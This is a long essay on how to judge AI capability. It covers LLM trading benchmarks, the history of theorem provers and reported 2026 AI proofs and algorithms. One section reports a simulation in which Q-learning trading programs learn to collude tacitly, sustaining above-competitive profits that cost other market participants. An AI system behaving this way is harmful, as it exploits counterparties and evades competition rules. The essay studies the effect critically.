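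A longer test makes the second flaw worse. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna whether individual stocks had risen or fallen over 20-day periods in 2022. With no data to consult, it was right 75% of the time, whereas always guessing the more common direction would have been right 53% of the time. A model that remembers prices from the test period can appear to trade well without being able to predict prices.

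A test on past prices is either too short to rule out luck or long enough to include years covered by the model's training data. To avoid both problems, a test would have to start after the model's training. For a model released in 2026 with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, the test would end in about 2042, when hardly anyone would still want to use the model.

### Scoring decisions instead of profits

Wang's benchmark reduces these problems but doesn't remove them. It covers a rising market in 2026, a falling one in 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020. Six models chose once a week among 56 large US companies, in a total of 91 runs. In some runs, Wang hid the company names and dates to make it harder for the models to recognize what they were trading. The table shows the returns from those runs and from some simple alternatives.

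| | 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest model average | −0.6% to 8.1% | −8.4% to 1.4% | 0.9% to 25.4% |
| S&P 500 fund | 12.1% | −18.6% | 17.2% |
| All 56 stocks in equal amounts | 11.4% | −12.4% | 40.1% |
| Trend-following rule | 19.0% | −5.9% | 67.4% |

The models look good in 2022 mainly because they kept more than half of their money in cash, so they lost less than the market. The 2020 column is also misleading, because Wang selected companies that are large today, which leaves out those that have shrunk since 2020. Almost any way of buying these stocks would therefore have looked good that year.

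To separate skill from such effects, Wang calculated each run's alpha, the return left after subtracting what the portfolio would have earned from its exposure to the market and a few broad styles of investing. For example, someone who keeps half their money in an index fund gets half of the market's gain without choosing any stocks, and their alpha is zero. No run had a statistically significant alpha. But with only about a year of data, a run would have needed an alpha of about 14% a year to reach significance, so this result alone doesn't rule out a useful amount of skill.

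Wang also compared the stock in each of the 9,101 purchases and sales with the S&P 500 over the next five trading days. On average the decisions came out 0.10% behind the index, with a margin of error of about 0.2 points, so any advantage was very small at most. The choices were also about as good as random stocks from the same industry on the same day. Scoring decisions is more precise than scoring profits because it provides thousands of observations instead of one yearly return, though decisions made on the same day are not fully independent.

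The models tended to buy stocks with favorable headlines, but when Wang removed the headlines, or gave each company another company's headlines, two of the models did not do measurably worse. The test could have missed a benefit of a few percentage points a year. In the 2020 crash, the agents sold most of their stocks as prices fell and bought them back late, as many human investors do.

The models were much better at following instructions. When Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30% of its money in cash in uncertain or dangerous markets, the share it held in stocks fell in all six comparisons, by about 30 percentage points on average.

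None of the six models was among the most capable of late 2026. They also worked from a prepared summary and could not research companies themselves. A more capable model that could do its own research might do better. When OpenAI released Astra, it published a statement from Jane Street saying that Astra was clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol in the firm's evaluations of "trading intuition", but the statement gave no scores.

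### Why a good trader may earn nothing

Even a test with no luck and no memory would be a poor measure of intelligence, because traders compete with each other. A trading opportunity shrinks as more people use it, whereas a search question has the same answer however many people know it. If good news raises the value of a company's shares from $10 to $11, the first buyers may pay $10.10, but they push up the price, and later buyers pay $11 and gain nothing. Wang found no measurable profit left an hour after a headline appeared, so a model that trades at the next day's opening price is too late to profit, even if it understands the news perfectly.

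The standard a trader has to meet rises with the ability of other traders. If every firm used the same model, none would gain an advantage from it, however capable it was. Most professional fund managers, who have human-level intelligence by definition, fail to beat an index fund over long periods. We should therefore expect a language model to fail to beat the market whether it is well below human level or as good as a typical professional.

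Success over a short period is weak evidence too. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has real skill, enough for a ratio of 0.5 measured against the index instead of a safe investment, and a 70% chance that it has none. A skilled model beats the index in 69% of years and an unskilled one in 50%. If the model beats the index in its first year, the probability that it is skilled rises only from 30% to 37%.

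A researcher can learn more from two weeks of BrowseComp than from two years of trading. The answers are already known, other searchers don't make them harder to find, and each question is a nearly independent trial. The main weakness of search tests is that a model may have memorized the answers. Researchers can largely fix this by writing new questions, but they can't create new market history for trading tests.

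### Trading programs that learn to collude

In one set of experiments, trading programs developed what looks like a social skill. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which several traders have private information about what an asset is worth. Each tries to profit from it, but large orders move the price and reveal the information. The traders earn more as a group if they all trade cautiously, though each has an incentive to trade more than the others.

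Suppose two such traders earn $3 each per round if both are cautious and $2 each if both are aggressive. If only one is aggressive, it earns $4 and the other $1. In a single round, each trader earns more by being aggressive, whatever the other does. But if one trader responds to aggression by being aggressive for the next three rounds, the other gains $1 once and then loses $1 three times, so both do better by staying cautious.

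The simulated traders used Q-learning, a simple form of trial-and-error learning, as Yang (2025) explains in slides about the study. They were not language models. Each trader keeps a table with a score for every action in every situation. After each round, it moves the score of the action it took slightly toward the sum of the profit it made and the value of the situation it ended up in. If an action has a score of 10 and turns out to be worth 14, a learning rate of 0.1 raises the score to 10.4. The trader mostly picks the action with the highest score and occasionally tries another.

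The programs sustained higher profits than competition would allow, without any agreement, communication or intent. Dou and colleagues identify two ways this happened. In one, the programs learned to trade aggressively after the price moved in a way that suggested another program had stopped trading cautiously. In the other, they shared a bias in how they learned. An aggressive trade sometimes loses money through bad luck, and a program that then gives such trades a lower score may rarely try them again, so it never learns that they are usually profitable. If all the programs make this mistake, they all trade cautiously.

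Neither way requires much ability. A program needs a table, a great many rounds of practice and a market whose rules stay the same. It doesn't need any information about whether it has rivals or what they are thinking. The second way even depends on the programs learning badly. Because the study is a simulation, it shows that such programs can restrain competition, but not that any trading firm's programs do.

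In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), the columnist Aaron Brown objects to the word "collusion", asking how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement. His objection matters for the law, which often depends on whether people agreed to something, but it matters less for judging the programs' abilities, because he and the researchers agree that there was no intent. Two language models might reach the same arrangement by reasoning about each other's interests. That would take far more general ability, but their profits could look the same.

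## Theorem provers before language models

A computer can check almost at once whether a mathematical proof is right if someone has written it as a formal proof, whereas it can take many years of results to tell whether a trader has skill.

A formal proof is a list of statements in a symbolic language. Every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules, and the last line is the theorem. In 1956 a computer program proved that any statement that implies its own denial must be false, which American Scientist describes as hardly an earthshaking novelty. In the system of *Principia Mathematica*, the book in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic, the proof takes three lines:

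1. If "A or A", then A. (This is an axiom.)
2. If "not-p or not-p", then not-p. (This is line 1 with "not-p" in place of A.)
3. If "p implies not-p", then not-p. (This is line 2 again, because "p implies q" is short for "not-p or q".)

To check this proof, a computer only has to compare symbols. It needs no information about what p stands for.

Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. Trying every sequence of steps, shortest first, will eventually find a proof if one exists. But with ten choices at each step, there are 10²⁰ sequences of 20 steps, and a computer that tests a billion a second needs about 3,000 years to try them all. Checking a finished 20-step proof takes only 20 steps. A computer a thousand times as fast gets only three steps further in the same time. If the statement has no proof, the search may never end, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no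 algorithm can decide for every statement whether a proof exists. A useful prover therefore has to find the proof while trying only a tiny fraction of the sequences.

### The Logic Theorist and a faster rival

Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw created the Logic Theorist in 1956. According to *A fully automatic problem solver with human-style output* (Ganesalingam and Gowers, 2013), Newell and Simon had studied how they proved theorems themselves and turned their habits into heuristics. For example, the program worked backward from the theorem. It looked for an earlier result that would give the theorem in one step, then tried to prove whatever that step still required.

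The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia*. Its proof of theorem 2.85 was better than the book's, according to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*. Its makers listed the program as a co-author of a short article, but *The Logic Theorist and its children* reports that the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* rejected the article.

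Two years later the logician Hao Wang wrote a program that did far better without imitating human reasoning. In *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960), he reported that it proved more than 200 theorems from *Principia*, including all 52 of the Logic Theorist's, in under three minutes of computing time, not counting input and printing. One theorem that had taken the Logic Theorist 12 minutes took his program about three seconds, though on a different computer.

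These theorems contain only simple statements combined using "and", "or", "not" and "implies". Hao Wang's program used fixed rules to remove one of these words at a time. It turned "if not (P or Q), then not P" into "if P, then P or Q", and then split "P or Q" into a list of its parts. Since P now appeared on both sides, the theorem was true. The program never had to guess which step to take, and the procedure always ended.

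Hao Wang wrote that Newell and his colleagues had "failed even to kill the chicken with their butcher's knife." He had shown that the theorems the Logic Theorist proved could be proved without reasoning as a mathematician does, which undercut the program as evidence that a computer could reason that way. He was surprised to find that even the harder logical theorems in the book, which involve "for every" and "there is", all belonged to a class for which a simple procedure was enough. This was the kind of shortcut described in the argument about narrow successes, and Wang found it almost immediately.

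### Resolution

Most of mathematics lies outside that class. Resolution, which Alan Robinson published in 1965, became the standard method for the general case. Its single rule is that "A or B" and "not-A or C" together imply "B or C". To prove a theorem, the program adds the theorem's negation to the axioms and applies the rule until it reaches a contradiction.

Suppose the program has to prove that 12 is even. It starts with three clauses, the last of which is the denial of the theorem:

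1. x is not a multiple of 4, or x is even.
2. 12 is a multiple of 4.
3. 12 is not even.

"x is even" in clause 1 conflicts with clause 3 if x is 12. The two cancel and leave a fourth clause, "12 is not a multiple of 4". This cancels with clause 2 and leaves nothing, which is the contradiction. Much of the method's power comes from matching clauses in this way, because the program finds that x should be 12 without trying every number.

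Resolution was so much more effective than earlier methods that most researchers stopped trying to copy human reasoning, even though people could hardly read the proofs. But resolution does not specify which clauses to combine. A program with 1,000 clauses has about 500,000 pairs to consider, and every new clause can combine with all the earlier ones. Adding true but irrelevant facts can therefore make a prover worse, whereas people do not usually get worse at mathematics by learning more of it. In the early 1970s, the discovery of NP-complete problems suggested that no method would be fast on every theorem, even in the simple logic of Hao Wang's first program.

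Woody Bledsoe, a researcher at the University of Texas, gave up on pure resolution after seeing it do poorly on problems that people find easy. In 1972 he and two students presented a program that used more human methods and could prove, for instance, that the limit of a product is the product of the limits. By 1977 Bledsoe thought that progress depended on using the knowledge people had built up over thousands of years to direct the search. Nobody had a good way to put that knowledge into a program. When funding for AI ran out, many of his students had to move to more commercial work.

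### The Robbins conjecture

The best-known success of these provers concerns Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In 1933 Edward Huntington showed that all its laws follow from three equations. Shortly afterward Herbert Robbins conjectured that a simpler equation could replace the third. Write x + y for "x or y" and n(x) for "not x". The first two equations say that the order and the grouping of the terms in a sum make no difference. The third, in Robbins's version, is:

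n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

All three hold in ordinary logic, where the last one means that x is true exactly when "x or y" and "x or not y" are both true. The open question was whether everything that satisfies these three equations also satisfies all the other laws of Boolean algebra. Robbins and Huntington could not prove it, and neither could the logician Alfred Tarski and his students.

On 10 October 1996 EQP, a program written by William McCune, finished a proof that all Robbins algebras are Boolean. It had run for about eight days on one processor and used about 30 megabytes of memory. McCune's paper *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (1996) also describes what people contributed. In the early 1980s Steve Winker had shown by hand, with some insight from computer searches, that it was enough to prove that two elements C and D exist with n(C + D) = n(C). EQP assumed that no such pair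 existed and derived a contradiction. McCune chose the search strategy, including a limit on how long an equation could be before EQP discarded it. Afterward he had another prover reconstruct the proof in full detail, and a very simple program checked the result.

Beeson, in *The Mechanization of Mathematics*, quotes a front-page New York Times story, according to which EQP's proof "would have been called creative if a human had thought of it." The proof was only 15 lines long, but the program found it by searching through an enormous number of equations. Ganesalingam and Gowers point out that nothing in the first few lines of such a proof shows that they lead toward the goal. Mathematicians usually find a proof by identifying the main difficulty and working out how to get around it, which is little use when the steps look arbitrary. The arbitrary-looking steps therefore made the problem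 hard for people but suitable for a machine.

The theorem was also minor. *Corrections and Comments on Robbins Story in the NY Times*, from Argonne National Laboratory, where McCune worked, lists a few theoretical applications and no practical ones.

Provers other than EQP also did well. In the late 1990s the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram tried the latest provers and found that some routinely produced proofs of hundreds of steps with little or no guidance. In Wolfram Science's *Automated theorem proving*, he describes their ability at such problems about equations as vastly greater than any human's. But the same kind of program could fail on a problem that seemed trivial to a person.

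### Proofs that computers checked

The proofs of some more famous theorems also depended on computers, but people devised the arguments. According to the four-color theorem, four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring countries differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to 1,476 cases, by Beeson's count, and a computer worked through them using a long calculation the two had specified in advance. The journal's editors still wanted a second, independent program to confirm the result.

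In 2004 Georges Gonthier announced that he had checked a proof of the four-colour theorem with Coq, a proof assistant. He then led a team that did the same for the Feit–Thompson theorem, a result about groups with an odd number of elements, and finished in 2012. *Ganesalingam and Gowers on automated theorem-proving* notes that the original proof, from 1963, filled 255 pages. Jeremy Avigad, a mathematician who worked on the project, recalls in *Automated Reasoning for Mathematics* that Gonthier avoided automated search because he doubted that it would work on such a scale. People therefore supplied the steps and Coq verified them.

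The Kepler conjecture is that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the usual way of stacking oranges. Mathematicians used computers both to prove it and to check the proof. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that combined a long argument with large computer calculations. The referees could not be completely sure it was correct, so he started a project to check all of it formally, which succeeded in 2014.

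A proof assistant guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the definitions people have given it. In *Automated reasoning for the working mathematician*, Avigad (2019) describes how he and two students proved a theorem about prime numbers using a software library with a faulty definition of "prime". They later showed that no number was prime under this definition. Their proof still worked after the definition was corrected, but Coq or any similar program would have accepted it even if it had depended on the error.

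Computer checks of proofs helped mathematics greatly but gave almost no evidence about general intelligence. Formal proofs are designed to be verified without insight, so a machine that verifies them shows only that the format works.

### The prediction of 1958

Newell and Simon had expected computers to find important theorems much sooner. In a speech on 14 November 1957, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), they predicted that within ten years a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem." Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reproduces the passage, in which they also predicted that a computer would become chess champion and write music that critics would find beautiful. The mathematician Richard Bellman objected at once. *Letter to the Editor* (Simon and Newell, 1958) summarises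 his view that the predictions were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist.

Bellman was right about the ten years. The closest any program came was in 1966, when someone was guiding a prover called SAM toward a known theorem. The user, not the program, noticed that an equation SAM had derived led directly to the answer to a related open question.

Whether the prediction later came true depends on how its terms are defined. Beeson says it did in 1996, when EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, and notes that the chess prediction came true only months afterward. Each had taken about forty years. Colton, in *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics*, interpreted "discover" and "important" more strictly. He concluded that no computer had both discovered and proved a theorem that mathematicians regarded as important. The Robbins conjecture is consistent with his conclusion, since Robbins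 had proposed it six decades before the proof.

Simon and Newell based their forecast partly on how fast the field was moving. But the early successes were short proofs, and each additional step multiplies the size of the search. Going from no theorems to 38 in a few months was no guide to how long it would take to prove a hard one.

### The view from mathematics

The program that Ganesalingam and Gowers described in 2013 belonged to Bledsoe's tradition. They banned large searches and complicated calculations, which computers are good at, to find out how people manage without them. They limited the program to "routine" problems, meaning those a good mathematician typically solves easily and without backtracking.

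One such problem is to show that the overlap of two open sets is open. A set is open if, for every point in it, all points within some positive distance are also in the set. For a point in both sets, the program took a distance η that works for the first set and a distance θ that works for the second. It then needed one distance that works for both, and found the answer, the smaller of the two, in its library of standard solutions.

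The program wrote up its steps in ordinary mathematical English. Gowers posted 15 write-ups on his blog, three for each of five problems, without revealing that a program had written one of each three. None of the readers who commented suspected it. When he told readers about the program and asked them to identify its write-ups, about half chose correctly, partly because it ended every proof with "we are done". This test measured the program's writing much more than its mathematics. The program produced its sentences from templates, it could not yet do proofs by contradiction, and existing provers could already solve all of its problems.

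Ganesalingam and Gowers used a test problem from the 1970s to show what those provers lacked. In the problem, S is a set of operations in a group, and whenever x and y are in S, so is x combined with the reverse of y. The task is to show that S also contains the reverse of each of its operations. Given an operation b in S, a mathematician sees that b is the only one available, so it has to be used for both x and y. Combining b with its own reverse gives the operation that does nothing, so that operation is in S. Using it for x and b for y then gives the reverse of b.

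The older program, by Raymond Reiter, worked backward from the goal and tried to reach it in one step by using b for both. It then had to prove that reversing b is the same as doing nothing. It tested this on a small group, found it false and went back. The detour did little harm here, but in a long proof such detours lead to more of them. People avoid this, Ganesalingam and Gowers wrote, "in ways that we do not fully understand," so mathematicians couldn't simply tell programmers how to do it. Nine years later, Gowers's *Outline of a proof-finding algorithm* (2022) still described an algorithm for fairly routine proofs.

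Avigad thought automated reasoning had had "almost no impact at all on mathematics". This surprised him because long chains of exact steps ought to suit a computer. His explanation was that provers do well on large, uniform problems in a restricted language but usually fail when the reasoning is more open-ended. Mathematicians also move constantly between numbers, polynomials, matrices and other structures, each with its own rules, and a general prover has trouble keeping track of which rules apply.

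He also found that most of the best writers of formal proofs used very little automation. They had to fill in some steps by hand anyway, so they learned the library thoroughly and then no longer needed a prover to search it. In one of his own projects, a tool that sent problems to outside provers occasionally saved him ten minutes but failed most of the time. The automation he found most useful in 2019 was his text editor's autocomplete for theorem names.

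### Provers in industry

The main users of these programs were outside mathematics, and Avigad agrees that automated reasoning had a significant impact on checking hardware and software. A circuit that divides one 64-bit number by another has 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible inputs, so engineers can test only a tiny fraction of them, whereas a proof covers them all. The value of such proofs became obvious in 1994, when a mistake that cost Intel $475 million came to light in the division circuit of its Pentium chip.

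Robert Boyer, one of Bledsoe's students, and J Strother Moore built a family of provers for this kind of work. Their programs tried a short list of heuristics, from safest to riskiest, and applied the first one that fit. In the mid-1990s, engineers used one of these provers, ACL2, to verify the division routine of AMD's K5 processor. They guided it by having it prove intermediate results first.

These proofs are long and tedious, but most of their steps are shallow and the engineers know exactly what they want to prove, so the machine does not need to have an original idea. Competition also pushed the field toward narrower programs. By the mid-1980s, according to Wolfram Science, engineers more often verified their designs with methods specific to "and", "or" and "not" than with general provers. The industrial record shows that provers were useful, but it gives no reason to think that they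 were becoming more general.

### What the record justified believing

Around 2013, the provers' successes were weak evidence that human-level AI was near, because each depended on a kind of problem that suited long, exact search. Their failures were better evidence about how far away it was, because they showed that no prover could choose its steps as well as a competent mathematician. Faster computers alone would not fix this, since the number of possible sequences of steps grows exponentially with the length of a proof. There was good reason to conclude that human-level AI would need at least one important new idea.

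The record was a much worse guide to how long that would take. Beeson, who counted fewer than 100 theorems first proved by a computer, wrote that a 500-page computer proof of a famous open question was "not imminent." He was right at the time, but anyone who projected the slow progress since 1956 far into the future was also assuming that nobody would find a better way to choose proof steps.

If a program could learn which two of the ten choices at each step are worth trying, it would find the 20-step proof among 2²⁰ sequences, or about a million. The search that takes 3,000 years would then take about a thousandth of a second. Frequent wrong guesses would be tolerable, because a checker would reject every faulty proof. Provers could therefore improve suddenly after decades of slow progress. The program would need many formal proofs to learn from, and people had begun to produce them by checking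 old theorems with proof assistants. The skeptics who asked for a proof of the Sylow theorems in 2013 were right that no existing prover was close, but by 2024 AlphaProof, a system that learned to choose its steps, was solving Olympiad problems.

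## Theorem proving with language models

In AlphaProof, Google DeepMind replaced the hand-written heuristics of earlier provers with a language model that proposes the next step of a proof. The proof assistant Lean, which the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) dates to 2013, accepts or rejects each step. DeepMind then uses these results to train the model to propose better steps.

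Suppose the theorem is that the sum of two even numbers is even. The program starts with a = 2k and b = 2m, and its goal is to find a whole number n for which a + b = 2n. If the model proposes n = k + m, Lean changes the goal to 2k + 2m = 2(k + m), and ordinary algebra finishes the proof. Lean would also accept n = k, but the new goal would be 2k + 2m = 2k, which is false unless m is 0. Lean checks only that a step is legal, so the model has to learn which steps are useful from which attempts end in a finished proof.

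If a theorem needs ten steps and the model picks a good step half the time, it completes the proof in about one attempt in 1,000. Training then makes the steps of that proof more likely. A model that picks a good step 80% of the time succeeds in about one attempt in nine. Nobody has to grade the attempts, so the model can train on millions of problems. But if it picks a good step only 5% of the time, it needs about 10 trillion attempts to find its first proof, and until then it has no success to learn from. Developers therefore need a large supply of problems, including easy ones.

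### AlphaProof

Mathematicians had written far more problems in ordinary language than in Lean, so DeepMind had a language model translate about a million of the ordinary-language problems into Lean, often in several ways. This produced about 80 million formal statements. Many translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could practice on those too, because a wrong translation is usually still a precise statement that it can try to prove or disprove.

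Before practicing, AlphaProof's model had learned from code, mathematical text and about 300,000 proof steps that people had written in Lean. It also estimated how close each unfinished proof was to completion, so the search could concentrate on promising ones. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof kept training during the test. It practiced on many variants of each problem, such as special cases, until it could solve the original.

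At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, which is silver-medal standard and one point short of gold. According to Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, *Nature* published DeepMind's paper on the result in November 2025.

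AlphaProof worked under easier conditions than the contestants. People translated the problems into Lean for it, and it took up to three days on a problem, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. It was also a narrow system that could only write Lean proofs. But its method was much less specialized than the procedures of the 1960s. Hao Wang's program worked because the theorems in one book happened to belong to a simple class, whereas AlphaProof could practice on any subject that people can express in Lean.

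### Gold medals in ordinary prose

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each gave that year's Olympiad problems to a general language model. Both models solved the first five of the six problems and scored 35 points, the minimum for a gold medal. They read the problems as the contestants did, wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose and kept to the contestants' time limit. Former medalists graded OpenAI's answers, and the contest's own graders marked Google's.

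The startup Harmonic reported gold-medal results the same year with formal proofs from its specialized system, Aristotle, which it released in October. But general models had caught up with specialized systems without using a formal language. This matters for the question of human-level AI because a specialized prover's success may be largely due to a design that is useless elsewhere, while a general model uses the same network to solve an Olympiad problem, write a program and answer a question about history.

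A model described as "general" may still have been prepared specifically for mathematics, though. Google said that it had given its model a collection of good solutions and some general advice on Olympiad problems. Reed's argument that AI gets good at whatever it can practice still applies, because mathematics is unusually easy to practice. The gold medals show that one system can have many skills, but they are weaker evidence that learning mathematics made the models better at anything else.

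People have to check proofs written in prose. By late 2026 AI companies usually released a Lean version as well, which a computer could check, so people could trust proofs that hardly anyone had read.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how regularly prime numbers occur. Near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these proportions predicts about 455,055,600 primes below 10 billion. The true number is 455,052,511, so the prediction is off by about 3,100. The hypothesis is equivalent to saying that, from x = 2,657 onward, the error always stays below

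√x × ln(x) / 8π

For 10 billion, this limit is about 92,000. Riemann himself stated the hypothesis as a claim about where the zeta function equals zero.

Claude had already failed at the problem once. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had asked Claude to work on the hypothesis, and that Claude had instead found a new result about the zeta function. Claude offered to write up the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Two Anthropic mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, then worked out how the result related to earlier research.

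On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis itself, which he had found with Claude. He had planned to work on the problem since he was a student. By his account, he started from two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting and steered Claude to a part of the real problem that resembled it. Claude then did most of the rest. The argument is based on a known proof of a similar hypothesis about polynomials, which uses repeated roots. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a repeated root, so Claude instead applied a certain operation repeatedly. It proposed about √X repetitions for a sum of length X, an idea that Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians.

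Alpöge's guidance may explain why the model succeeded after failing in August, but the model may also have improved in those three months, so the two attempts don't show how much he contributed. Still, the proof did not come from simply telling a machine to solve the problem.

The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is 17 million lines long. Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish it. Yet *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof as correct the next day, confirming that the code compiled and that several independent checkers accepted it. Two of these checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that one checker finished in 28 minutes. He used Claude to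 run the checks, but the verdicts came from the checkers.

A proof assistant can't check whether a formal statement means what people think it means, as Avigad found when his software library had a faulty definition of "prime". In this case, experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Two comparison tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement.

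A shorter version, with 76,000 lines, appeared on 25 November. Michael Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), reported that his computer checks confirmed this version too, along with a more general theorem that the proof covers. Mathematicians call the ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the human version the de Bruijn factor (the blog Computational Complexity, 2026). If the factor were 10, the shorter version would correspond to about 200 pages of ordinary mathematics, which a specialist could read.

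### Faster algorithms

3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. For −7, −2, 3, 4 and 10 the answer is yes, because −7 + 3 + 4 = 0. For a list of n numbers, trying every set of three takes about n³ steps. The method students learn takes about n². It sorts the list and then, for each number, moves two markers inward from the ends to look for a pair that cancels it. Researchers had made this slightly faster over the decades, but none had reduced the exponent.

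The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two places on a map. The standard methods take about n³ steps for n places. Computer scientists had so little success with either problem that they adopted the hypotheses that nobody could reduce the exponents, and used them to argue that many other problems were hard too.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted both hypotheses in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026). The exponent fell from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. These improvements remove a theoretical barrier but have no practical use yet. Even ignoring the algorithm's enormous fixed overhead, a list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers before the new 3SUM exponent halved the work.

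Claude found the algorithm without being asked to. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal research model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that relied on a related problem being hard. The model instead found a faster way to solve that problem, first for typical cases and then for all of them. It wrote 16 million tokens (words or parts of words) without human input.

Both 3SUM and shortest paths can be translated into a problem about triangles in a network, which can be solved by computing selected entries in the product of two long, thin tables of numbers. The new algorithm uses a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 but skips the calculations that affect only the unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried this approach with other formulas and failed, but it works with a formula that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981.

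So the ingredients were over forty years old, and people had devised the translations that made the discovery important. After Anthropic showed them the algorithm in September, the two researchers simplified and strengthened it and worked out further consequences. In November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) gave a different algorithm for 3SUM and extended it to sets of five or any larger odd number of numbers, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams had not managed.

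People contributed less to the main ideas of a new algorithm for minimum spanning trees. The problem is to find the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. If the three possible roads between three towns would cost 1, 2 and 3 million dollars, the answer is to build the two cheaper ones. In the best earlier method that made no random choices, the number of steps per possible link grew with the size of the network, though too slowly to matter in practice. Researchers had tried for decades to eliminate this growth.

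Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm without the extra factor on 23 November. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas came entirely from GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three checked the proof, then simplified and clarified it. Aaronson adds that his wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent about two years on the problem.

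This is the clearest 2026 case of a discovery by a general-purpose model, since Astra is a public model that people also use for office work and programming. An internal version of Claude, which Anthropic may have prepared specially for research, found the 3SUM algorithm. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026) credits AI with less, saying that two versions of Astra assisted with some of the proofs and with the writing.

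### Hundreds of proofs and few readers

On 6 October OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once, on the recommendation of an advisory group. The group included Timothy Gowers, whose own program could solve only routine problems in 2013. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that almost any of the dozen or so results he picked out could have been the result of the year in its area. Some came with Lean proofs, but almost no one had understood any of them yet.

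They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how well a fast algorithm can approximate the best answer to a hard problem. One such problem is to split the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A method from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8% of the maximum. The conjecture implies that no fast method can guarantee more, unless fast methods exist for all NP-complete problems.

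Moshkovitz had worked toward a proof of this conjecture for much of her career. She found OpenAI's paper so badly written that she thought nobody could read it without help from an AI. Many citations were irrelevant, and the paper did not explain why it could use earlier results despite theorems that seemed to rule this out. She got further by asking Astra, which used statements scattered across the paper to work out what one part of the construction was supposed to do.

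On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of Leslie Valiant's 1970s conjecture that the permanent of a square table of numbers has no computational shortcut comparable to the determinant's. For a table with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with 30 rows, both formulas have about 10³² terms. A well-known shortcut finds the determinant in tens of thousands of steps, but the best known method for the permanent takes about a billion.

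Aaronson thought the two proofs looked similar. Both shorten the calculation in an intricate way and then use diagonalization, a very old technique that constructs something that differs from every item on a list. Luck is a less likely explanation when two companies' systems reach the same result, but these systems had learned from the same literature, so their successes are not independent.

OpenAI's work on quantum Yang–Mills theory shows something that Lean can't check. Physicists use this theory to describe the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Its predictions work well, but nobody had proved that it was mathematically well defined in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). A $1 million Millennium Prize requires a proof of this and a proof that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. On 26 October, OpenAI released a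 computer-checked proof of the first part for the theory without matter. The second part was still open in late November.

A committee of five outside experts accepted OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang-Mills theory exists. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues also say that OpenAI did not properly credit the earlier human work on which the proof rests. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct but not how much of it is new, so judging what the AI contributed requires someone who knows the literature.

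### The Sylow test, thirteen years later

The skeptics of 2013 asked for a program that could find proofs like those of the Sylow theorems. Language models can recite those proofs, so only new theorems can test whether a model has the ingenuity the skeptics wanted.

Even a result that looks new may be in the training data. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems. The model had actually found solutions in published papers that the keeper of a list of Erdős problems did not know about, which was an achievement of search. Lean FRO mentions another Erdős problem from that month, for which two mathematicians found a counterexample to a conjecture and had ChatGPT write the Lean proof. While preparing their paper, they discovered that someone had published a different counterexample in 1947, decades before Erdős asked the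 question.

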